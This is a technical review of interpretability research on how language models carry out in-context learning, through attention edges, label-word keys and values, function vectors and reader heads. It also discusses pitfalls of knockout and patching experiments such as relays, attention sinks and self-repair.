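Bakalova and colleagues next replaced the information carried by particular edges with information from prompts that differed in only one aspect of the demonstrations. They found that the edges from the answers to the last position carry the task rather than the particular words. Performance stayed high when these edges carried information from other correct pairs, such as Montenegro with Podgorica, but fell sharply in four of the five tasks when the pairs were mismatched, such as Canada with Beijing.

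The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where mismatched pairs of athletes and sports preserved more than 90% of the accuracy. This may explain why wrong labels in a prompt sometimes do little harm. For a task like this, the model only has to learn what type of answer to give, because it can already match athletes to their sports.

The links between answers mainly carry the type of answer, and sometimes the task. For capitalisation with three demonstrations, fully corrupting these links lowered accuracy from 89% to 56%, but replacing their contents with those of other capitalised words lowered it only to 81%.

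The links between inputs carry the type of input, for example that the words are countries. Some of this information reaches the last position through the test input rather than through an answer word. With three demonstrations of capital cities, corrupting the input type on the edge from the test input to the last position lowered accuracy from 79% to 58%. Replacing the earlier inputs with other countries had no such effect. This is the clearest evidence in either study that the demonstrations contribute information through a route other than the edges from the answers to the last position.

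Evidence from these tasks also goes against the third step proposed by Cho and colleagues. If the last position attended to demonstrations because they were similar to the test input, changing the words that determine the similarity should disrupt this step. Bakalova and colleagues replaced either the keys at the answers or the query at the last position with those from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy barely changed. The tasks may explain the difference, since a classifier has to find the demonstrations that share the test review's sentiment, whereas any country and its capital illustrate the same rule.

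### When the demonstrations are ambiguous

Links between demonstrations matter more when single demonstrations don't identify the task. The verb "put" has the same form in the present and the past, so the pair "put, put" fits both the past-tense task and the copying task. When seven of the ten demonstrations were such pairs, the intact two-billion-parameter model still got 95% right. The parallel circuit fell from 93% to 56%, mostly because it copied the test verb. Adding links between successive inputs and answers raised its accuracy to 68%, and it needed further links, several through the separators, to reach about 90%.

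There are two ways these links could help. The ambiguous pairs could learn from the others that the task is the past tense, or the unambiguous pairs could change in a way that lets them override the ambiguous ones. Bakalova and colleagues distinguished these by replacing what the last position reads from one type of pair at a time:

| Pairs whose contents they replaced | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
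|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Prompt with only ambiguous pairs | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Prompt with only unambiguous pairs | 94% |
| Unambiguous | Prompt with only ambiguous pairs | 2% |
| Unambiguous | Prompt with only unambiguous pairs | 46% |

The second row counts against the first explanation. Ambiguous pairs processed without any unambiguous ones work just as well, so any information they would otherwise get from unambiguous pairs makes no difference. The 2% is unsurprising, because that replacement removes all evidence of the past tense. The 46% is more informative, because those replacements came from good past-tense demonstrations and differed only in being processed without ambiguous pairs. The unambiguous pairs must therefore take in some information from the ambiguous ones that makes them more effective.

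In a follow-up, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied function vectors. A function vector is the summed output of certain attention heads at the last position, and adding it to a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task. A prompt's function vector was close to a weighted sum of the vectors from each of its demonstrations alone, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Links between demonstrations could therefore work largely by changing the weights in this sum.

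To test this, they ran the model with and without attention between demonstrations, then combined the queries and keys from one run with the values from the other. Let $F(a,b)$ be the accuracy that the resulting function vector produces, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the run with links and 0 if they don't, and $b$ is the same for the values. The contribution of the queries and keys is the average of their effect under both settings of the values:

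$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

For example, if the four accuracies were $F(0,0)=40\%$, $F(0,1)=45\%$, $F(1,0)=60\%$ and $F(1,1)=70\%$, the queries and keys would contribute 22.5 points of the 30-point gain and the values the other 7.5. In the Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models tested, the queries and keys usually contributed more than the values, and their contribution was more consistent.

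So the links mainly change where the heads attend. In a past-tense prompt with three unambiguous pairs out of ten, the links raised those three pairs' share of the heads' attention to the demonstrations from 32%, about what an even split would give, to 61%. This could explain the 46%, because no pair has to stand out in a prompt with only unambiguous pairs, so keys taken from it may not attract enough attention when most of the other pairs are ambiguous. But Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together, so their experiment can't confirm this.

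### Do the separators carry the text or the format?

In Cho and colleagues' account, information from the text goes first to the separator, but in Bakalova and colleagues' ordinary tasks the separator is nearly dispensable. Corrupting every edge that involves a separator, except at the last position, lowered the smallest Gemma-2's score by at most eight points with ten demonstrations and the nine-billion-parameter version's by at most three.

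The disagreement probably arises mainly because setting an edge to zero also removes information about the template, which the random-word prompts keep. Bakalova and colleagues therefore argue that Cho and colleagues' cuts don't show that the separators carry information about the text.

Models depend heavily on the template. Cho and colleagues found that removing the line breaks, the colons and the words "sentence" and "sentiment" from film-review prompts lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 51.0%, about chance. Replacing each colon with "@" made almost no difference, so the model needs some regular marker, but it doesn't have to be a colon.

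A third set of experiments shows how easily the two roles can be confused. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept the labels visible to the test example but blocked it from attending to other parts of the demonstrations. Hiding template words such as "Answer:" lowered accuracy by 23 to 34 points on average in Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral models, while hiding the content words of the texts lowered it by less than four. The labels alone are therefore not enough for these models. But on news topics, Llama 2 7B fell from 85.0% to 0.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. It had probably stopped answering with a topic, which suggests that it lost information about the answer format.

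Bai and colleagues also compared hiding the content words from the test example with deleting them from the prompt. Hiding them gave accuracies 5.5 to 17.9 points higher in four models, although the test example could attend to the same kinds of token in both cases. The labels, template words and punctuation must therefore have picked up useful information from the texts, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it was at the separators.

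The model and task may matter too. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy averaged 81.4% with the template words hidden and 85.6% with the content words hidden, a much smaller difference than in the Llama models. Bakalova and colleagues worked only with Gemma. Their inputs were also single words or names, which an answer word can read directly, whereas a whole review may need a token that summarises it. Even in Gemma-2, though, corrupting the separators' edges lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% when most of the demonstrations were ambiguous.

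An experiment on Cho and colleagues' own prompts could settle the question for classification. A researcher would keep each colon and label but replace the information the label receives from the colon with what the same colon holds after a review of the opposite sentiment. If the model's answers changed, the separators would be carrying information about the review's text. If the answers stayed the same, but setting those attention edges to zero still hurt performance, the separators would be supplying mainly the format.

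## What is stored at a label token, and how is it read?

To answer the film-review prompt, a model needs the label of each demonstration and the class of the text before that label. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found both at the label word. The class of the text shapes the label word's keys, which determine how strongly later heads read from it. The label's identity is in the values, which those heads copy. Attention knockout can't separate the two, because blocking an edge removes the effect of the key and the value together.

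The experiments used three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) and mostly arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning a model can learn only from the prompt.

### From the demonstrations to the answer

Suppose a prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and complaints "bar". It might contain "We laughed all evening -> foo", "The train was late again -> bar" and a few more demonstrations of each kind, then end with "My room smelled of damp ->", for which the right answer is "bar".

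In Qwen's middle layers, heads called writer heads attend from each label word to its own sentence and add the sentence's class to the label word's vector. The vector at a "bar" then represents both the word and the fact that it followed a complaint.

At the last position, other heads compute the class of the test sentence. Two of them, in layers 22 and 23, contribute much of the result. Gao and Gao replaced only these two heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose test sentence belonged to the other class. This moved the answer 40% as far as replacing the test sentence itself.

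About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the test sentence with the keys at the label words. For the damp room, the keys at the "bar" tokens match best, so these heads read mostly from those tokens and copy the label to the last position. Later layers use the copied information to raise the score for "bar".

Reader heads resemble induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed induction heads as a major source of in-context learning. A reader head instead finds an earlier sentence of the same class as the test sentence and attends to the label that followed it.

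### Two swaps that separate keys from values

Gao and Gao score an answer by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats (natural-log units) means the right label is about seven times as probable as the other.

In their first swap, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt and left the sentences unchanged. In Qwen, this lowered the margin of the original answer by 7.18 nats. They then ran the original prompt with the values at the label words in layers 21 to 29 taken from the exchanged prompt, which reproduced 86% of the change. Copying both keys and values at the label words in every layer reproduced all of it, but this would happen in any transformer because the two prompts differ only at those words.

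The second swap kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the margin depends far more on the sentence's class than on the particular sentence.

The eight reader heads that attend most selectively show the contrast between keys and values most clearly. The table gives the change in margin, in nats, when only these heads' keys or values at the label words come from the altered prompt:

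| Change to the prompt | Keys copied | Values copied |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence changed to the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels lowers the margin through the values, and changing a sentence lowers it through the keys. However, the keys of these eight heads account for only about a fifth of the effect of changing a sentence. Copying from all heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. Gao and Gao also attribute this larger figure to the keys, but their list of results gives it for keys and values together.

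The evidence is also weaker outside Qwen. Changing a sentence lowered the margin by 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama. In Llama, the effect came through the label words in layers 7 to 20 and very little in earlier or later layers, which is consistent with middle layers writing the class there and later heads reading it. But that test also copied keys and values together, so it shows that the class is at the label words but not whether the keys or the values carry it.

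More demonstrations don't help if the class never reaches the label word. Gao and Gao found no sign that the models learned labels based on the third letter of a word or on rules about digits. In SmolLM3 and Qwen, they couldn't find these classes at the last position with a simple linear test either. When they added a class direction by hand, both at the test input and at the labels that matched it, accuracy on one such task rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it at only one of the two places had no effect. The matching heads could evidently have used the class if earlier layers had supplied it.

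### A repeated label opens the read

Most text contains no demonstrations, so heads that copied a label after every arrow would often make the model's predictions worse. In Qwen, the reader heads mostly stay inactive unless some label has appeared at least twice. When four demonstrations each had a different label, the model answered with one of those labels on only 10% of prompts.

The softmax makes it possible to switch the reading on and off. Suppose a prompt has $N$ label words, of which $n$ match the test sentence. Let $L$ be a reader head's score for a matching label, $S$ its score for the first position, and 0 its score for a label that doesn't match. If all other positions together contribute $r$, the share of attention on matching labels is

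$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

With twelve demonstrations, six of them matching, and invented values of $L = 2$, $S = 3$ and $r = 2$, the matching labels get 61% of the attention. Raising $S$ to 6 reduces their share to 10%, and 89% goes to the first position. The head still distinguishes matching labels from the others as well as before, but it copies very little from them.

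Qwen's repeated-label signal works mainly by lowering $S$. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label word to earlier copies of the same word, and later heads pass the result to the last position as a direction in its vector. Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts without repeated labels. In three strong reader heads, the first position's score relative to matching labels fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats. Adding a random direction of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

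The rest of this mechanism is less clear. Removing the sixteen heads eliminated only about half the difference between prompts with and without repeated labels. In another test, adding the direction raised the margin by 0.58 nats, but by only 0.43 when the researchers kept it out of twenty reader heads' queries. So about a quarter of the effect passed through those queries, and the researchers couldn't identify how the rest reached the output. The signal is also much weaker in Llama, which answered with a label on 67% of prompts without repeats.

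Experiments with small transformers trained from scratch suggest why the signal exists. It didn't appear when using the demonstrations always helped during training. When training included prompts that had no repeated labels and an unpredictable correct answer, the signal appeared in all four models that learned the task.

The attention formula failed on longer prompts. With constants fitted to prompts with twelve demonstrations, it worked well on prompts with one demonstration per class, where the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. On prompts with eighteen demonstrations, the errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula predicted too much attention to matching labels for more than nine in ten heads. In the invented example, it predicts that matching labels' share of attention rises from 61% to 68% when their number goes from six out of twelve to nine out of eighteen. Real heads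 instead tend to split a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, regardless of how many there are.

### Why single-head cuts miss the readers

When Gao and Gao removed twenty reader heads together in Qwen, by replacing their outputs with averages, the margin fell by 0.74 nats. The intact model's margin on such prompts averaged about 0.68 nats, so it lost roughly its whole preference for the right label. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed the margin by 0.02 nats. Removing the most important reader head alone reduced the margin by only 0.09 nats.

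Removing all twenty heads together roughly halves the odds between the two labels. If their effects add up, each head contributes about 0.037 nats on average. Removing one would then change the odds by less than 4%, which is easy to miss in a search through hundreds of heads.

No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs contributions from at least seven heads. The model uses many more. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven largest contributors in the last layers would reduce the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The actual reduction was 0.16 nats, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

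They also measured how much of the effect of changing a demonstration passes through the twenty reader heads. With rare words as labels, changing the class of a demonstration's sentence lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Copying only these heads' outputs at the last position lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60% as much. The share was similar with labels like "foo" and "bar". It was about half in Llama, and in SmolLM3 the twenty heads reproduced the entire drop.

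In one test, removing seventeen of the twenty heads lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Making the remaining three four times as strong recovered only about half of that, and making them eight times as strong made things worse. The removed heads must therefore supply something that these three lack.

### Heads that oppose the most recent label

Another 24 heads in Qwen suppress the label that appeared last. Removing them raised the correct label's average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing 24 random heads, but it also biased the model towards whichever label came last.

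The reader heads attend more strongly to recent labels, and the opposing heads normally correct for this bias. The opposing heads resemble those Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Pythia, which lower the score of a false answer that other heads copy from the prompt.

In Llama, testing heads one at a time would have missed this group. Removing any one of the 288 heads tested changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats. Removing the 24 heads with the most positive effects all at once raised it by 1.90 nats on new prompts.

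Gao and Gao expected that training Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the opposing heads, since a preference for recent labels does more damage in such prompts. After 400 training steps, removing the opposing heads raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after the same training with few demonstrations. The reader heads changed instead, and removing them lowered the margin about three times as much as before in both cases. How a model acquires its opposing heads is still unknown.

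### A summary of the task at the last position

According to other studies, the last position collects a summary of the task, and later layers apply it to the test input. In this account, in-context learning involves no matching between the test input and particular demonstrations.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by separating the summary from the demonstrations. In one of their prompts, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the answer is "Yellow". They first ran the demonstrations with a different test word, "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer, so that it would hold no information about "Corn". Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. They had also tried blocking attention to the test input instead of substituting another word, but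 this worked poorly.

On 18 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of normal accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% without the vector. The vector could also override demonstrations in the prompt. When the demonstrations showed the past tense but the vector was for the "-ing" form, LLaMA gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such a summary to particular heads. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output at the last position with its average from correct prompts and measured how much the right answer gained. The ten best heads in GPT-J form the set $A$, and the function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

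$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the last position about a third of the way through the model made it perform the task on new inputs. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, using only test inputs that the model got right with ten demonstrations:

| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with the vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
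| Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it.

These experiments show that a summary can be sufficient for many tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether the heads that carry this summary are necessary. They compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads sharply lowered accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations. Removing induction heads seemed to do some harm too, but when they spared the top function-vector heads, the harm in models above a billion parameters was no greater than from removing random heads.

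Few heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, but the two types are related. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both, yet a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads. Several function-vector heads in the Pythia models began as induction heads early in training.

But this isn't evidence against Gao and Gao's reader heads. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by using repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no classes to match. A head that matches complaints with complaints could score poorly on that test.

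### Which tasks fit which account?

The two accounts differ in what the last position has to read from the demonstrations. For a task like naming capitals, the model's weights already store the answers, so a vector representing "capital of" is enough. If the demonstrations instead label complaints "bar", the weights don't contain that pairing, so a summary would have to include it.

A function vector is also a poor representation of what a reader head copies. If the answer is "foo" in half the prompts and "bar" in the other half, averaging the head's outputs mixes the two labels equally. The average could still make the model answer with one of them, but it contains no information about which one fits the test sentence.

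The most direct comparison comes from Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, the same study of LLaMA-7B that also appeared as *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*. For capital cities, a vector from the last position of a prompt with three or more demonstrations made the model about as accurate without demonstrations as it normally is with them. They then tried tasks with arbitrary rules, such as answering 1 for strings longer than five characters and 0 for shorter ones. Here they also tested the vectors at the demonstrations' answers, which they copied into a prompt whose own answers were random:

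| Rule for answering 1 | Normal prompt | Averaged vector from the last position | Vectors from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| String of a's and b's longer than five | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| String of mixed letters longer than five | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit of five or more | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number at least as large as the first (16 demonstrations) | 71% | 56% | 61% |

Guessing would give 50%. The vectors from the answers work better in three of these tasks, as expected if the model has to consult several labelled examples. But they recover little more than half of the gain over guessing, and for digits the summary does slightly better. Zheng, Ma and colleagues conclude that these tasks have no task vector, which is a stronger claim than their results support. A single vector seems to hold some of the rule, but less than the answer positions do.

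Tasks like naming capitals also use information from the answer positions. In the same study, copying the vectors at the answers helped with capital cities, but the best layers for this were earlier than those for copying the vector from the last position. Todd and colleagues' ten heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' answers, and Bakalova and colleagues found that function-vector heads in Gemma-2 mostly use the edges from the answers to the last position. Both accounts can therefore involve the same attention edges, but they differ in whether the heads must pick out the labels that match the test input or can combine information from all the labels.

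Both kinds of reading can occur in a single prompt. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that promote all the possible labels and heads that favour the right label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of the first kind reduced the share of answers that were possible labels, right or wrong, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the second kind reduced that share by only about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%. Adding the outputs of the first kind to prompts without demonstrations restored most of the lost accuracy, so these heads behave like function-vector heads for these tasks.

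The second kind attended mainly to the test input, while Gao and Gao's reader heads choose a label by attending to the label words. The labels may explain the difference. A model can predict a natural label such as "positive" directly from the test review, but it needs the demonstrations to choose between "foo" and "bar".

Gao and Gao measured how much the meaning of the labels matters. In four tasks, they labelled sentences with words such as "animal" and "food", once correctly and once with the labels swapped. Qwen's margin for the label that fit the demonstrations averaged 5.40 nats with correct labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, 2.88, is the part that follows the demonstrations. Half the difference, 2.53, is the part that follows the meaning of the words, and it lies outside the circuit of reader heads. With correct labels, almost half of the model's preference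 can therefore arise without any matching between sentences.

Even a task that one vector can summarise may need heads that look something up in the prompt. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied patterns of three words in which the third repeats either the first or the second. Without demonstrations, Gemma 2 2B repeated the first word 1% of the time. Adding a function vector for that rule, multiplied by 25, raised the rate to 86%. When Wessel also removed nine heads that fetch the word from the test input, the rate fell to 13%. Removing seven heads that normally infer the rule instead left it at 65%, so the vector largely replaced the heads that infer the rule but not those that fetch the word.

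Adding demonstrations mostly strengthened heads that were already active. Some contributed eight times as much with ten demonstrations as with one. When Wessel copied the outputs of the circuit's heads from a ten-demonstration prompt into a one-demonstration prompt, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. The answer in this task is always one of the words in the test input, so the fetching heads, unlike Gao and Gao's reader heads, don't have to select among the demonstrations' labels.

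## When does a knockout result mislead?

A knockout can understate an edge's importance when the information gets through by another route, or overstate it when the block harms the model for unrelated reasons. Most of these errors have remedies, but some remedies introduce new errors.

### Relays

Blocking the last position from reading the subject closes only the direct route. In "Beats Music is owned by", information about the subject could still arrive through a relay such as this one (the layer numbers are invented):

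$$\text{Music} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{layer 12}\ }\; \text{owned} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{layer 25}\ }\; \text{by}$$

Information can also leak through earlier layers, since the last position may have attended to the subject before the blocked window begins. Geva and colleagues list this as a limitation, but point out that an edge is still critical if blocking it harms the prediction despite some leakage. Leakage is therefore a bigger problem for small effects than for large ones.

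Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measured relays in models that answer questions about images. These models turn the image into a series of tokens, which the words of the question can read. The task was to say where one object is in relation to another, with four possible answers. Salazar and colleagues blocked one group of edges at a time, in all layers:

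| Edges blocked | Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs, accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B on simple two-object scenes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 67.4% |
| Image to last position | 99.5% | 64.7% |
| Image to question words | 59.0% | 25.0% |
| Question words to last position | 99.5% | 29.2% |

With the image blacked out, both models score 25.0%. In Qwen, the direct cut does not lower the score, but blocking the question words from attending to the image lowers it by 40.5 points. A researcher who made only the direct cut might conclude that the model answers without using the image.

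In LLaVA, blocking either of the relay's two steps lowers accuracy to the level of guessing or close to it. In Qwen, blocking the second step has no effect, although the information must enter the last position over some edge. Salazar and colleagues suggest that it may pass through the special tokens of the chat format, which none of their knockouts covered, or that the model may switch to the direct route. Blocking both routes into the last position at once, including the special tokens, would test these explanations.

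The importance of relays also depends on the task. *Direct or Mediated?* blocked attention over five-layer windows in four audio models. When the models answered questions about a recording, blocking the answer tokens from attending to the audio had comparatively little effect, and the route through the prompt's words mattered more. When the same models transcribed speech, these direct edges were consistently important.

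In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, the likely relays are the punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no, between the question and the answer. Blocking the last position from reading the question lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%. The drop is only 5.6 points, but guessing would give about 50%, so the model lost almost two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

One remedy is to block the relay tokens too, but this also removes whatever those tokens contribute themselves. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, this broader block gave less clean results. Blocking the first step of the relay is usually better. For "Beats Music is owned by", this stops "is" and "owned" from attending to the subject, while "by" can still attend to "is" and "owned".

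### Why does blocking the first token do so much damage?

Blocking attention to the first position harms GPT-like models whatever word is there, mainly because many heads use that position as an attention sink. These heads send their surplus attention there because the position's value vector usually adds little to the output.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six models of about seven billion parameters, the last position gave between 63.9% and 79.5% of its attention to the first token and itself, averaged over all heads and layers. If a head gives 75% of its attention to the first position, masking that position multiplies every other weight by four. If the first position's value vector is close to zero, the head's output also becomes about four times as large, although it contains no new information.

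The reader heads in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* show how this could affect a prediction. They mostly attend to the first position until some label has appeared twice. In the invented example given earlier for their attention formula, this left only 10% of the attention for the matching labels. Masking the first position would raise the labels' share to 85%, so the knockout would activate a process that was inactive in the normal run.

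Blocking the attention sink can affect the main result on factual recall because the first token is often part of the subject, as "Beats" is in "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the subject then also blocks the sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, so as much as a third of the original drop may come from losing the sink. But 40% could be an underestimate, because leaving "Beats" unblocked also gives the last position part of the company's name. The true effect of losing the subject's information probably lies between 40% and 60%.

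The attention sink would also explain why Endy and colleagues found that Mamba, which doesn't use attention, depends little on the first token.

The easiest remedy is to begin every prompt with a special start token and never block it, so that the sink contains no part of the subject. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) does this in its study of mental arithmetic, after finding that blocking the start token severely damaged performance. If a content word has to come first, a researcher can use value zeroing instead of masking, so that the sink keeps its attention. But zeroing the first token's value isn't always harmless, and it clearly changed the success rate in Zheng and colleagues' robot model.

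### Unnatural states

Even when the first token stays unmasked, masking shifts attention to the remaining tokens. The later layers may then get vectors unlike any they normally receive. Cho and colleagues measured a 30.6-point loss when they cut the separators off from their texts, and these unusual vectors may account for part of it.

Mamidanna and colleagues tested how much the method of blocking matters. They gave Llama-3-8B sums such as 42 + 20 + 15 and tested how many layers could run without passing information between tokens. In the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, no token received information about the other numbers in the sum. The last position could then read from the other tokens in only two layers, and the rest of the calculation had to be completed there without further input from them.

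Their method, context-aware mean ablation, replaces each token's vector after layer 15 with an average:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s \,\mid\, s_t)}\left[\,x_t^{15}(s')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is a random sum of the same form, with the same token at position $t$. For the "20" in the example, the average is taken over the vectors at that position in sums such as 7 + 20 + 61 and 88 + 20 + 3. This average still represents a 20 in the middle of a three-number addition, but contains no information about the 42.

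They compared this with four other ways of withholding the same information. The table gives the share of sums that the altered model got right, among those that the intact model got right:

| What each token has after the first 15 layers | Sums still right |
|---|---|
| An average over sums of the same form | 99.5% |
| Its unprocessed starting vector | 0% |
| An average over prompts made of random tokens | 0% |
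| A vector computed with attention only to itself and the start token | 0% |
| A vector computed from a prompt with only the start token and itself | 0% |

A researcher using only one of the last four methods would have concluded that the numbers must interact in the first 15 layers. The fourth is ordinary masking that leaves the sink open, so doing so was not enough to prevent that conclusion here.

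Masking nearly every token can be harmless elsewhere in the model. Zhou and colleagues also left only the first token and the current one open, but only at the last position and in later layers. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which models often complete with wrong answers like "frog". Masking raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%, because some late heads promote the wrong answer. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best starting layer. Still, accuracy would be unlikely to improve if masking had pushed the model far outside its normal range.

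The difference is probably due to how much the mask removes. Mamidanna and colleagues masked every position from the first layer, so the vectors couldn't even encode that their tokens were part of a sum. They attribute the failures partly to this missing information and partly to unusual vectors, but the comparison can't separate the two causes.

### What should replace the blocked information?

Using averages or matched values instead of masking avoids some of the damage, but the result then depends on which prompts supply those values. For example, Gao and Gao kept 67 heads in Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The 67 heads looked no better than random ones when the averages came from ordinary text, but clearly better when they came from matching few-shot prompts.

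Ordinary text has no demonstrations, so averages taken over it remove the task's format as well as its content. The named heads may then receive input they can't use. A set of heads can therefore fail such a test either because it is the wrong set or because the rest of the model no longer gives it usable input.

Matching the two prompts too closely causes the opposite problem, because the information they share stays in place. Mamidanna and colleagues' averages keep the operators and the position of each number, so the experiment can't show whether the model needs early attention to work these out. The researcher first has to decide which information the test should remove.

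An average over many prompts may be a vector that the model never produces on any single prompt. Values from one matched prompt avoid this, but they carry information specific to that prompt, which can conflict with the rest of the input.

Salazar and colleagues found that a result can reverse when patched vectors conflict with the rest of the input. They prompted Qwen3-VL-4B to name the shape in an image, and replaced the vectors at the question words, in all layers, with those from a run on an image of another shape. The model still named the shape in the original image on all 200 pairs. They then replaced the image with random noise and restored the question words' vectors from the normal run. This time the model named the right shape on all 400 images. The question words evidently hold enough information to identify the shape, but they don't determine the answer when the image tokens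 indicate a different one.

### Spare routes and self-repair

The same shape-naming task shows how a knockout can miss an edge that the model uses when the information can also travel by another route. The conflict test suggests that the last position normally gets the shape directly from the image tokens. But when Salazar and colleagues blocked those edges in every layer, accuracy stayed at 100%. On photographs of everyday objects, where 96.7% of answers had followed the image in the conflict test, blocking the edges raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

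They conclude that knockout shows what a model can do without a route, whereas patching with a matched example shows which route it normally uses. The distinction is useful, but the conflict test doesn't prove the model normally uses only one route. The last position may read both the image and the question words but follow the image because its signal is stronger.

A knockout can also miss a weak route when a stronger one determines the answer. Khan and colleagues retrained Laya, a model that chooses among options with names and descriptions, to follow an option's description instead of its name. When they moved the names to other options' descriptions, the retrained version followed the name on only 11% of questions. Blocking the edges to the names reduced this to 5%, which suggests that it barely used the names any more. But when they blocked the edges to the descriptions instead, versions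 retrained in this way again followed the name, on 56 to 58% of questions. These versions were still using the names, but the descriptions normally determined their choice.

In self-repair, later components change their behavior in response to the block. This can hide most of the block's effect, as in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, or all of it, as in Zeng and colleagues' hybrid model. If most components respond in proportion to the lost signal, as Ahmad and colleagues found, repair will usually shrink the effect rather than remove it.

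There are two partial remedies for hidden routes:

- Researchers can block several routes together. If neither cut does harm alone but both together do, each route can replace the other.
- They can hold later parts of the model at their normal values. In one of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues fixed the attention weights in all layers outside the blocked window, so later heads couldn't start reading from somewhere else. The MLPs could still respond, so this prevents only some of the repair.

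Accuracy can also miss a change that a finer measure would detect. Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B where a shape was in an image, then replaced the image with noise and tested whether the question words alone could supply the answer. The model ranked the right answer first among the four allowed answers on all 400 images, an accuracy of 100%. But the word it would actually have written, the most probable one overall, was "center" on 399 of them, and the right answer had regained little of its probability (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1). Measuring log probability would also reveal a loss of confidence too small to change the answer.

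### Results that had to come out that way

Some experiments can have only one outcome, whatever mechanism the model uses. Suppose two few-shot prompts are identical except that "foo" and "bar" are swapped. A researcher runs the first prompt but replaces the keys and values at the label words with those from the second prompt in every layer.

In the first layer, all other positions start with the same vectors in both prompts. They now attend to the second prompt's keys and values, so they compute what they would compute in the second prompt. The second layer therefore starts with the second prompt's vectors at these positions, and the same argument applies to each later layer, so the last position must give the second prompt's answer.

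Gao and Gao got this result. In SmolLM3, for example, the replacement changed the margin between the two labels by −5.55 nats, the same as swapping the labels in the prompt. They use the result only to check their code. It is not evidence that the label words store the task.

A replacement is informative when it could have failed. Replacing only the keys and values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced −2.94 of the −5.55 nats in SmolLM3, so a little over half of the effect is available at the label words in those layers. In Qwen, where groups of heads share keys and values, replacing the values of just three of the 72 groups in those layers reproduced about half of the effect.

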